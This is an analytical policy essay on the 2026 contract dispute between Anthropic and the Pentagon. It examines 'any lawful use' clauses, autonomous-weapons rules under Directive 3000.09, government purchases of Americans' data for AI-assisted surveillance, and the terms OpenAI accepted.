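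They also cite the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government is not liable when its general public acts happen to disrupt its own contracts. A Secretary who rewrites an internal policy to escape a contract is probably not performing such an act. Even new legislation does not always excuse the government. In the US Supreme Court's *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), two companies had paid $156 million for oil leases subject to a set of named laws and regulations. Congress then passed another law that delayed drilling. The Court held eight to one that the government had broken its contracts and must return the money. The new law still took effect, so a supplier that relies on a dated clause or a ban should expect compensation at best if Congress overrides it.

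### The arguments over the clause

One practical argument for the clause is that it gives every supplier the same rule. The Department uses models from several developers, often inside other firms' products. If each developer kept its own usage policy, an officer would need to know which model was behind a tool and what its maker allowed. But a uniform rule need not be permissive, because the Department could put the same ban in every contract. The Department also doesn't insist on uniform wording everywhere. In October 2026 it issued contract templates on the "ideological neutrality" of AI models, and *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that each part of the Department may tailor them to its own purchases.

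Michael's main argument was about accountability. He told DefenseScoop that it would be undemocratic for one company to dictate "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". The argument is strongest where Congress has considered a practice and decided to allow it, and weaker where Congress has passed nothing and the rule in force is a directive the Secretary can rewrite.

Congress has passed little legislation on AI, and Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported that few laws limit what the government can do with it. Astral Codex Ten explains why older laws may not be enough. Agencies could already buy large collections of personal data, but reading every message in them took too much work. That protected people even where no statute did, and a model that can read everything removes the protection without any change in the law.

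Defenders of the any-lawful-use clause can reply that existing laws cover new tools without naming them, and that a company unhappy with the law should lobby Congress. Toh also wants Congress to write the rules, but he thinks large-scale AI analysis of Americans' data already conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, even though the Supreme Court has not directly addressed the question. The clause lets this analysis begin before Congress and the courts decide, while a ban in a two-year contract delays it for two years. Delay has drawbacks too, especially if the use turns out to be both legal and valuable, but the Department can buy another model in the meantime.

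The need for speed in war gives the Department a better argument. Michael described a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, which is too little time to study a vendor's terms. But it is also too little time to study the law of armed conflict, so commanders and their lawyers settle those legal questions beforehand, and they could do the same with usage restrictions. Officers do train in the law of war and have lawyers who know it, whereas nobody has trained them in what a particular company means by "mass surveillance". Vague company terms would therefore be a real burden on them, though narrow terms with definitions agreed by both sides would greatly reduce it.

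Critics also object that the clause lets the Department judge its own conduct. Michael's answer to CBS News was that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (quoted in Business of Tech, 2026). The history of the NSA's programme is a reason to want more than trust. However, someone has to make the first decision about what is lawful, and a supplier is badly placed to make it because it lacks the classified facts and answers to its owners rather than to voters. The government at least has inspectors general and congressional committees, although they were slow after 2001. A ban agreed in advance avoids much of this difficulty, because the supplier helps to write the rule but does not apply it.

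Contract wording cannot solve the problem of secrecy, but it matters once a leak or an investigation reveals what the Department did. If the contract bans a use, the supplier only has to show that the use occurred, whereas under an any-lawful-use clause it must also show that the use was illegal, possibly against a legal opinion that it is not allowed to read.

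## Contract terms on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 contains the most detailed US rules on autonomous weapons, but it is only Department policy, so an any-lawful-use clause might not give a supplier the right to insist that the Department follow it. Anthropic wanted its own limit, and how much that limit added depends first on what the directive already requires.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

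The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012, classifies a weapon by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find, track and rank potential targets and determine when to fire.

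| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | The operator's power after activation | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Keeps control over which targets the weapon engages | Not required |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | The weapon | Can stop an engagement | Required, except for some defensive uses against equipment |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | Possibly none | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

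An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type of target. An officer who sends a drone to attack a column of tanks she has picked out is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If she tells it to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, the drone selects the targets, so the weapon is autonomous.

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not say what level is appropriate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. The standard does not require a person to approve each shot,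 and a commander might meet it by deciding where, when and against what to release the weapon.

The directive requires developers to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it specifies that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything.

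Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, must also approve the first time as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must approve the second time. In cases of "urgent military need" the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

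Michael Horowitz, the official whose office oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive permits a weapon that chooses and kills human targets with nobody watching if the weapon passes the tests and the reviewers approve it.

The Department did not revise the directive in 2025. In mid-2026, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, but the Department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A supplier that relied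 on the directive in February 2026 would have been relying on rules that the President ordered updated four months later.

### Anthropic's restriction and its premises

The usage policy for the Department's work prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", according to sworn evidence quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei publicly used the phrase "fully autonomous weapons". Neither phrase is a term in the directive. "Fully" suggests that Amodei did not mean weapons with a human supervisor, which the directive counts as autonomous. "Warfare" could cover more than weapons, and "lethal" seems to exclude systems that destroy only equipment.

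Anthropic first argues that Claude cannot yet do this job reliably. The company based this on its own training and testing, but Lin's account of the emails includes no error rates, so outsiders cannot check how unreliable Claude was. Her account also doesn't mention any officials replying that Claude was ready. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable".

A model that does well in ordinary tests could still be bad at identifying targets. In a hypothetical district with 10,000 vehicles, 50 of them military, a model that classifies each kind correctly 99 percent of the time would flag almost all the military vehicles. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,950 civilian ones, so about two-thirds of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. An analyst with a second source of information could rule out most of those civilian vehicles, but an autonomous weapon would fire on them. The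 mistakes would also repeat, because drones running the same model tend to fail in the same way, and an enemy who found a disguise that worked once could use it against all of them.

Laboratory scores, high or low, would not settle the matter, because the error rate of a fielded weapon depends on its sensors, the terrain and enemy deception as well as on the model. The weapon's designers can also confine it to a small area, a short period or a setting with no civilians, where even a mediocre classifier might do little harm.

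The next premise is that mistakes are grave. A weapon that misidentifies its target may kill civilians or friendly troops, and nobody can reverse that. This is hard to dispute, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer people to machines, since people make the same mistakes and a weapon that fails to fire can also cost lives. The fair comparison is with the soldiers the weapon would replace. Anthropic's argument works only if Claude is worse than those soldiers, or at least if nobody knows that it is as good.

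Anthropic concluded from this that it should not license the use yet, so its usage policy required customers to agree not to use Claude for it. The inference is reasonable for a manufacturer that knows its product's weaknesses, but there were alternatives to a flat prohibition. Anthropic could have given the Department a written warning and left the decision to the Department's testers, or the contract could have allowed the use once a complete weapon had passed an agreed test. A test would have suited an argument about reliability better than an open-ended ban, because the contract would have specified in advance what evidence would lift the restriction.

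### Reliability and moral objections

Better models could remove Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons, at least as Amodei stated it. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, which suggests he did not oppose them in principle. Frontier models have improved quickly, so a restriction justified in early 2026 might no longer be justified when the two-year agreement ended.

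Anthropic sometimes put its objection in moral terms. In the litigation it stated that separating Claude from its usage limits would "contradict our deeply held values". This is compatible with an objection based on the models' current limits if the value is that a company should not sell a product for lethal work the product cannot do safely. Officials who read the statement could still reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would drop the restriction once the models were good enough.

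Other critics would keep a ban no matter how well the weapons performed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and non-governmental organizations want international regulation or a ban for ethical reasons. One common ethical objection is that a person should make, and answer for, every decision to kill.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, takes a position between these two. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but that close ground combat requires judgment that more data and computing power will not supply, such as telling whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, he authorised his men to shoot at what radio intercepts, his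 snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated was the enemy. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

His story partly undercuts his conclusion, because the human judgment that failed was his own, and he grants that AI might have caught the contradictions in his information. He also predicts that machines will never read such scenes well enough, but progress in AI has often proved such predictions wrong. Better technology would not change the importance of what he did next, which was to tell his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A weapon cannot take responsibility in that way, although the officer who released it could.

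A supplier that objects to autonomous weapons on moral grounds needs a contract that bans them permanently, whatever tests show. If its concern is reliability, the contract needs to define the task, set a performance standard and include a review date.

### The Department's replies

The Department says it does not seek weapons that operate without human involvement. This has some support, as Just Security found no reports that the US military had authorised offensive fully autonomous weapons, though it also found no direct statement from the Department that it was not deploying any. Just Security mentions projects that could eventually produce such weapons, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

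Since the dispute, the Department's interest in the field has grown. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command makes it more likely that, during the life of a contract signed today, someone will propose a weapon that selects its own targets. Its name does not show that the Department wants such weapons, because a person can remotely control an unmanned vehicle the whole time.

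If the Department has no plans for such weapons, Anthropic's restriction would have had little effect on it in the short run. In that case, the Department's refusal looks like a stand on who sets the rules or a wish to keep the option open, both understandable reasons. A vaguely worded restriction can also interfere with other things the Department wants to do.

The Department's second reply is that its own testing decides whether a weapon is fit for use. Anthropic knows how Claude behaves on its own, but the Department has the advantage of being able to test the finished weapon, with its sensors and operators, against soldiers playing the enemy. The presidential memorandum of June sets the same goal as Anthropic, requiring military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Department and Anthropic disagree about who certifies that a system meets that standard.

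The strength of this reply depends on how well the Department follows its procedures, and the recent evidence is mixed at best. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported on the Department's AI projects, including weapons for recognising targets. Officials said that projects did not always closely follow the Department's own AI guidelines, according to Eisner's (2026) account of the findings in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The office the Department chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month of the ultimatum, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The June memorandum also gave intelligence and defense officials 120 days to submit standard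 methods for testing national-security AI, which suggests that they did not yet have them in the spring.

These findings weaken the case for asking a supplier to rely on the Department's process alone, particularly when Hegseth had just set up a board to waive requirements that are not in statute. But they concern general guidelines and staffing, and the thinly staffed policy office does not test-fire weapons. They don't show that the Department has fielded a weapon without the tests in Directive 3000.09.

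Finally, the Department argues that some defenses must act faster than people can, as in Michael's example of the hypersonic missile. The argument is sound for those defenses, and the directive already allows them. Anthropic's restriction could be read as either allowing or prohibiting them.

### Missile defense and drone swarms

Under the directive, a battery that protects an air base by firing automatically at incoming missiles, while an operator watches and can stop it, is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It does not need senior review, because it targets equipment to defend an installation with people in it against a "time-critical or saturation" attack.

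Anthropic's wording fits this case badly. The battery is autonomous and used in warfare, but shooting down a missile normally kills nobody, and with a supervisor present the weapon is not "fully" autonomous in the usual sense. The restriction is better read as allowing the battery, but an officer should not have to infer that from the word "lethal". One more sentence in the contract could have exempted supervised defense against missiles, drones and other targets without people aboard. The contract would need a separate term for crewed aircraft attacking the base, since the directive's exemption for attacks on equipment may well include them even though destroying one would probably kill the pilot.

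The example may also have little to do with Claude. Missile batteries have run on fast, specialised software for decades, and a general-purpose language model is an unlikely choice for aiming an interceptor. It might more plausibly help staff plan where to put the batteries or interpret warnings from several sensors, and a person would still control the weapons.

Drone swarms are harder to classify because a swarm can change category in flight. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous at launch, since an officer selected the formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the officer's selection still covers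 what they hit.

A contract that only banned autonomous weapons would leave the same uncertainty, and the Department's staff would initially resolve it. The drafters could instead require the swarm to seek new approval if the formation breaks up, which is safer for bystanders but useless where the enemy jams the radio link. Or they could let the swarm continue for a fixed time within a fixed area, which accepts some risk of hitting the wrong vehicle. Someone with military experience should make that choice, and the Department knows more about such details than a software company does.

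Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend more on procedure than on engineering. The defense company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks, and the company says an operator supervises them. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision to attack, so in practice the military has reportedly used them as semi-autonomous weapons. If such a drone ran a model like Claude, the Department could cross Anthropic's line by changing its instructions to crews, without changing the software or doing anything the supplier would notice.

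A weapon does not need a frontier model to be autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, and Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. Anthropic's restriction applied only to the Department's use of Claude, so it could not have prevented the United States from building such weapons with other software or from matching an enemy that had them.

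### Ranking targets, and the strike on Minab

In the use that matters most at present, a model reads intelligence reports and images and ranks possible targets by priority, and an officer approves or rejects each one. If this happens inside a weapon, the directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous, because it allows such weapons to rank targets as long as the operator keeps the decision. If it happens in separate planning software, the directive may not apply, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

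Several people have asked the Department to close this gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Department how its updated directive would prevent friendly fire involving either weapons or the tools that recommend targets.

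Anthropic's restriction left the same gap, whether or not the company intended it. Claude was reportedly helping analysts identify potential targets through the Maven Smart System, and the company did not object. During the Iran war, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International called it an unlawful US strike that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch called for it to be investigated as a war crime. Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, but that if it had, the use would not have violated the company's red lines.

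He read the restriction correctly. If a person approved the targets, the strike was not fully autonomous, and the restriction did not cover the number of deaths or the legality of an attack. His ignorance was also unsurprising, since the supplier cannot see how its customer uses the model. The interview does not show that Claude or any other AI system chose the school.

The answer exposes a weakness in the reliability argument. If Claude makes too many mistakes to select targets alone, it will make the same mistakes when it recommends targets, and the only safeguard is the person who checks. Suppose five targets in a list of 100 are wrong. One officer might catch four of them, but another who has 20 seconds for each target and no other source of information may approve the whole list. All five strikes would then go ahead, just as they would without an officer. The restriction permits both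 arrangements because each has a human in the chain.

Anthropic can answer that it had to set a limit somewhere, and that a human check, even a hurried one, stops some errors and leaves someone accountable. That is a fair defense of having the restriction, but not of asking for nothing more. A term based on reliability could have required that an officer confirm each recommended target using a source other than the model, and have enough time to do so. The Department might have found such a term more intrusive than the ban it rejected, because it would have governed how officers were already working in a war. Anthropic would also have had no way to check that they complied.

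## Contract terms on surveillance of Americans

Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance of Americans was that Claude would make it far easier, in ways the law had not anticipated. More capable models strengthen this objection but weaken the company's objection to autonomous weapons, which was that Claude was not good enough for them.

### What the law forbids and allows

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search someone's home or private papers. Courts traditionally did not extend this protection to records that people had given to a third party, such as a bank or a phone company. The Supreme Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) explains that the Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven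 days of a customer's location records.

In June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment covers even a few hours of location data held by a technology company, because people reasonably expect records of their phone's location to stay private. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the Court as finding that the police intruded on this privacy interest when they "demand[ed] the information".

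FISA normally requires the government to get a court order for each target of wiretaps and similar foreign intelligence surveillance by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies target foreigners abroad without individual orders. The agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the targets' messages, including those to and from Americans.

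Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance has continued. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire, and that the surveillance court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. Once those orders expire, the government will generally need an order for each target unless Congress revives the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that supporters wanted to revive it through the annual defense bill before the arrival of a Democratic majority, which would probably reform the programme. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Two senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary".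 The scope of lawful surveillance could therefore widen or narrow within months.

Executive Order 12333 governs much other intelligence work. The order and its procedures let the Department collect information for a wide range of foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes. The rules are stricter for data about "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and most American organisations, but agencies have a lot of discretion in applying them. A 2024 policy on commercially available information calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data sets, but each agency decides whether a data set contains a "substantial" volume of information identifying Americans and, if so, which safeguards to apply. Just Security notes that the policy does not list even location data as sensitive. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 replaced the Biden administration's safeguards for AI in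 national security. It requires agencies to respect Americans' civil liberties and privacy laws but does not specify how.

### Buying what the government would need a warrant to demand

Suppose the Department wants a week of location history for a woman in Ohio. Under *Carpenter*, it needs a warrant to get this from her phone company. But a weather app on her phone may also have recorded where she went, and the app's owner may have sold the records to a data broker. The Department can buy them from the broker without a warrant, because federal agencies take the position that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to produce records.

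This position has some logic, since a private buyer could get the same data and nobody forced the broker to sell it. But the records reveal as much about the woman either way, and *Chatrie* makes it harder to argue that she has no privacy interest in them. In March, *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) noted that the executive branch had never published its legal reasoning on these purchases and that no independent court had reviewed them.

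The Department acknowledges that it buys such data but has not revealed how much. Just Security lists several purchases that journalists and members of Congress have uncovered. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Laperruque calculates that if one percent of the app's users were American, the military was collecting location data on nearly a million Americans. The Defense Intelligence Agency receives phone location data that includes devices in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that adds over 100 billion records a day.

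The dispute between the government and Anthropic may really have been about purchases of commercial data on Americans. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, by the privacy group EPIC, quotes a New York Times report that the government wanted Anthropic to allow "the collection and analysis of unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", including location and browsing records.

### From single records to mass surveillance

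Anthropic argued that the government may lawfully hold each of these records, but that analysts never had time to combine them for whole populations. It argued that AI removes this limit, so lawful conduct can amount to mass surveillance.

The government maintains that holding the records is lawful, so the Department could hardly dispute that premise. A court might still reject it, and some of what Anthropic wanted to forbid would then already be illegal.

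History supports the claim that a shortage of labour limited surveillance. During the Vietnam War, the Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At that rate, a million files would have taken about 15,000 agents. But computers eased this limit long before language models did. Intelligence agencies have used Palantir's Gotham platform to combine data sets and reveal a person's routines, contacts and regular journeys. So the shortage mainly protected material that someone had to read and interpret.

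This is also where language models add the most. Older tools usually linked records through a shared name or phone number. Just Security cites studies in which language models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some of the people in a set of redacted interviews. Models can also infer people's politics from text that never states them. An analyst could ask a model to list everyone in a data set who is likely to attend a protest against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration agency, without giving it any names.

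Anthropic's conclusion also depends on the premise that surveillance is harmful because of what the government ends up knowing, however it obtained each piece. A defender of the purchases would say that the method matters, and that buying what anyone can buy is different from breaking into a house. The Supreme Court has leaned towards Anthropic's view, at least for location data. In *Carpenter*, Chief Justice Roberts objected to "a detailed chronicle of a person's physical presence", and no single entry in such a chronicle reveals much.

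### The cost of profiling a million people

The Department has not published costs for this kind of work, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose it has bought a year of location, browsing and social media records on a million Americans and wants a one-page profile of each person's habits, friends and political views. An analyst works 2,000 hours a year and costs $75 an hour. Reading one person's records and writing the page takes her five hours by hand, or half an hour with older software that organises the records. A language model processes 200,000 tokens (word fragments) per person at $2 per million tokens, or 40 cents per person. An analyst needs half an hour to check a finished profile. The table excludes the cost of buying the data and setting up the systems.

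| Method | Analyst hours | Analyst-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5,000,000 | 2,500 | $375 million |
| With older software | 500,000 | 250 | $37.5 million |
| By model, checking 1 profile in 100 | 5,000 | 2.5 | $775,000 |
| By model, checking every profile | 500,000 | 250 | $37.9 million |

With spot checks, a model requires about a thousandth of the labour of doing the work by hand, and a hundredth of the labour required with older software. Even if the model's price were ten times higher, the total cost would be about $4.4 million, little more than one percent of the cost by hand.

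The amount of checking matters much more. If an analyst had to check every profile, the job would take as long as it does with older software. A contract that required this would restore much of the old limit without forbidding any use. The checks would also protect people from mistakes. If 5 percent of the profiles contained a serious error, 50,000 people would have false information in their files, and checking one profile in a hundred would find only about 500 of those errors. Just Security warns that analysts may also trust a model too readily, because they fear more blame for missing a threat than for acting on a false alarm.

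Anthropic also worried about reliability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company thought Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an officer might ask it for one man's associates and get files on everyone he had ever emailed. Better models may solve that problem, but they would also make profiling a million people cheaper and more accurate.

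### The Department's definitions and the role of Congress

The Department says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, and Emil Michael has argued that the law and the Department's own policies already bar it. Both statements could be sincere and still leave the gap open. The government does not count buying commercial data as surveillance, because it does not force anyone to hand the data over. Laperruque explains that the government has also long maintained that "surveillance" covers collecting data but not searching data it already holds. Under these definitions, the Department could profile all million people in the example and truthfully deny conducting mass surveillance.

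A contract can avoid disputes over what counts as surveillance by naming the prohibited conduct. For example, a ban on using Claude to compile profiles of Americans from purchased records would apply whether or not anyone calls that surveillance.

The Department has legitimate uses for bulk data. The Spokesman-Review notes that buying it can provide valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals. Location records might show, for instance, that a phone which often visits a foreign embassy has also been circling an American submarine base. Finding that phone means searching the records of many innocent people. A ban on all analysis of bulk data would rule out this useful search, but a narrower term could allow it and still forbid profiles of everyone else in the data.

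Michael's argument that Congress should write the rules is stronger here than for AI in general, because Congress has considered data purchases. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. A supplier that bans analysis of such data achieves part of what the House voted for without the Senate's consent. But the Senate's inaction was not a decision to approve the purchases, and no statute requires a company to help analyse what the government buys.

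A law would work better than a contract because it could stop every agency from buying the data, whichever model the agency used. The idea has support on both the left and the right. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that AI makes it more important to close the data-broker loophole. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a November letter in which 27 groups opposed renewing Section 702 through the defense bill and asked Congress to close the loophole. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to at least make federal law enforcement disclose what it buys. Until Congress acts, a restriction like Anthropic's is only a stopgap that covers one company's models.

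### The refusals of September 2025

Critics also object that "mass" and "surveillance" are too vague to administer, and Anthropic's dealings with law enforcement agencies give them some evidence. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, September 2025) reported that the company had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. It would not make an exception to its usage limits for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE, and were especially inconvenient because Claude was, in some cases, the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

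Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, told Albergotti they worried that Anthropic was enforcing its policy selectively for political reasons and using vague terms so it could interpret them broadly. Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement. OpenAI's policy prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that police with legal authority may monitor people.

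The officials had a good point about the policy's breadth. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* quotes a rule against using Claude to track a person's location or communications "without their consent". Read literally, this rule would stop the FBI from using Claude to track a kidnapper, even with a warrant. The charge of political bias has less support. Albergotti noted that the policy had long been in effect, and his report gives no example of Anthropic allowing one agency a use that it refused another.

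Anthropic's restriction on the Department was narrower because it covered only "mass" surveillance. But officials who remembered the refusals had some reason to expect the company to read this wording broadly too.

### Suspects, cleared staff, bystanders and foreigners

An analyst who looks up one suspect in purchased location records is not conducting mass surveillance in any ordinary sense, even if the database covers millions of people. A search is harder to classify when the analyst knows the place but not the person. In *Chatrie*, police looking for a man who had robbed a credit union in Virginia asked Google which phones had been nearby. The same kind of search around a large protest could return records on thousands of people. A contract could cap the number of people whose records a search may return, or require the analyst to name a specific crime or threat.

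A ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" could also be too broad, because it could cover staff screening. Millions of Americans hold security clearances and agree to continuing checks as a condition of keeping them. A system that read all their financial records and public posts every day would fit the plain meaning of the phrase, but it is hardly the abuse that Anthropic described. The contract could exempt people who have consented, but it would then need a rule for their spouses and friends, who appear in the same records and have not consented.

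Foreign intelligence is harder still, because agencies collect Americans' messages along with those of their targets. Amodei supports the use of AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, and if Claude summarises a target's conversations, the summary will include what any Americans wrote. A ban on summarising conversations that include Americans would make Claude nearly useless for this work.

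Searching the same messages for a particular American is more deliberate. The FBI made 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that such searches legally need no warrant, while privacy groups want Congress to require one. An officer could not tell from the words "mass surveillance" whether 7,413 searches are too many. OpenAI's amended clause forbids only intentional surveillance, which could allow a great deal of purchased data, because the government expects to collect Americans' records without targeting them.

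Anthropic's restriction does not protect foreigners, although brokers sell their data too and a model can profile them as easily as Americans. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, Irion calls for multilateral rules against AI-powered mass surveillance. Amodei's appeal to democratic values partly justifies the omission, because a government can use profiles of its own citizens against voters, protesters and political opponents, and it has much less power over people abroad. That is a reason to protect Americans first, but foreigners lose just as much privacy when they are profiled. A supplier can set wider limits, as Microsoft did when it cut off services that an Israeli military unit was using to monitor Palestinians. But a ban on all mass surveillance of foreigners would forbid much of what intelligence agencies do, and the Department would almost certainly have rejected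 it.

It is unclear whom the restriction protects. The wording for the Department's work, "mass surveillance of Americans", covers an American living in Berlin but perhaps not a French student in Chicago. The phrase Amodei used in public, "mass domestic surveillance", covers the student but perhaps not the American. Changing "Americans" to "US persons" would clearly include permanent residents but still leave out the student.

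## The terms other suppliers accepted, and what one refusal achieves

Anthropic's two restrictions covered only its own models. If the Department could use another company's model for the forbidden work, Anthropic's refusal would not protect Americans from being profiled. The refusal's effect therefore depends largely on the terms other suppliers accepted. Of those suppliers, only OpenAI appears to have published any contract language for its classified work.

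### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, and published parts of the contract the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI's three red lines for this work rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

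The general permission lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. Use must also fit "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Department sets its own operational requirements, and the published text doesn't identify the protocols, so OpenAI could enforce little under these conditions.

Under the weapons clause, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment, a looser standard than control. Where no rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing, so on a strict reading it could permit the weapon that Anthropic wanted to exclude. The clause treats other high-stakes decisions the same way, barring the model only from those that existing rules already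 reserve for a person.

The sentence on testing does slightly more, because it cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. If the Department loosens its testing rules in the update that President Trump ordered in June, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 standard still applies to its models. It could also treat a skipped test as a breach of contract.

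The original surveillance clause mostly requires the Department to follow laws that already bound it. The Department must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and similar rules. It may use the system for domestic law enforcement only as far as existing law permits, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police. The clause also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". This ban adds little, because almost all monitoring has some constraint on it and "these authorities" are the same laws.

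On 2 March the two sides added stronger language. The Department may not "intentionally" use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is stricter than the law as federal agencies understand it, since they maintain that they can buy such data without a warrant. It is also wider than Anthropic's restriction in one respect, because it covers the deliberate tracking of even a single American, not only "mass" surveillance.

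The new ban opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Department could read to mean that the ban prohibits only what the law already prohibits. That would cancel most of its effect. The mention of purchased data counts against this reading, because it would be pointless if the ban allowed every lawful purchase. The word "intentionally" gives the Department more latitude. An analyst who asked the model to profile a million Americans from purchased records would be monitoring them intentionally, but one who searched the same records for a foreign spy could say that she saw the Americans' data only in passing.

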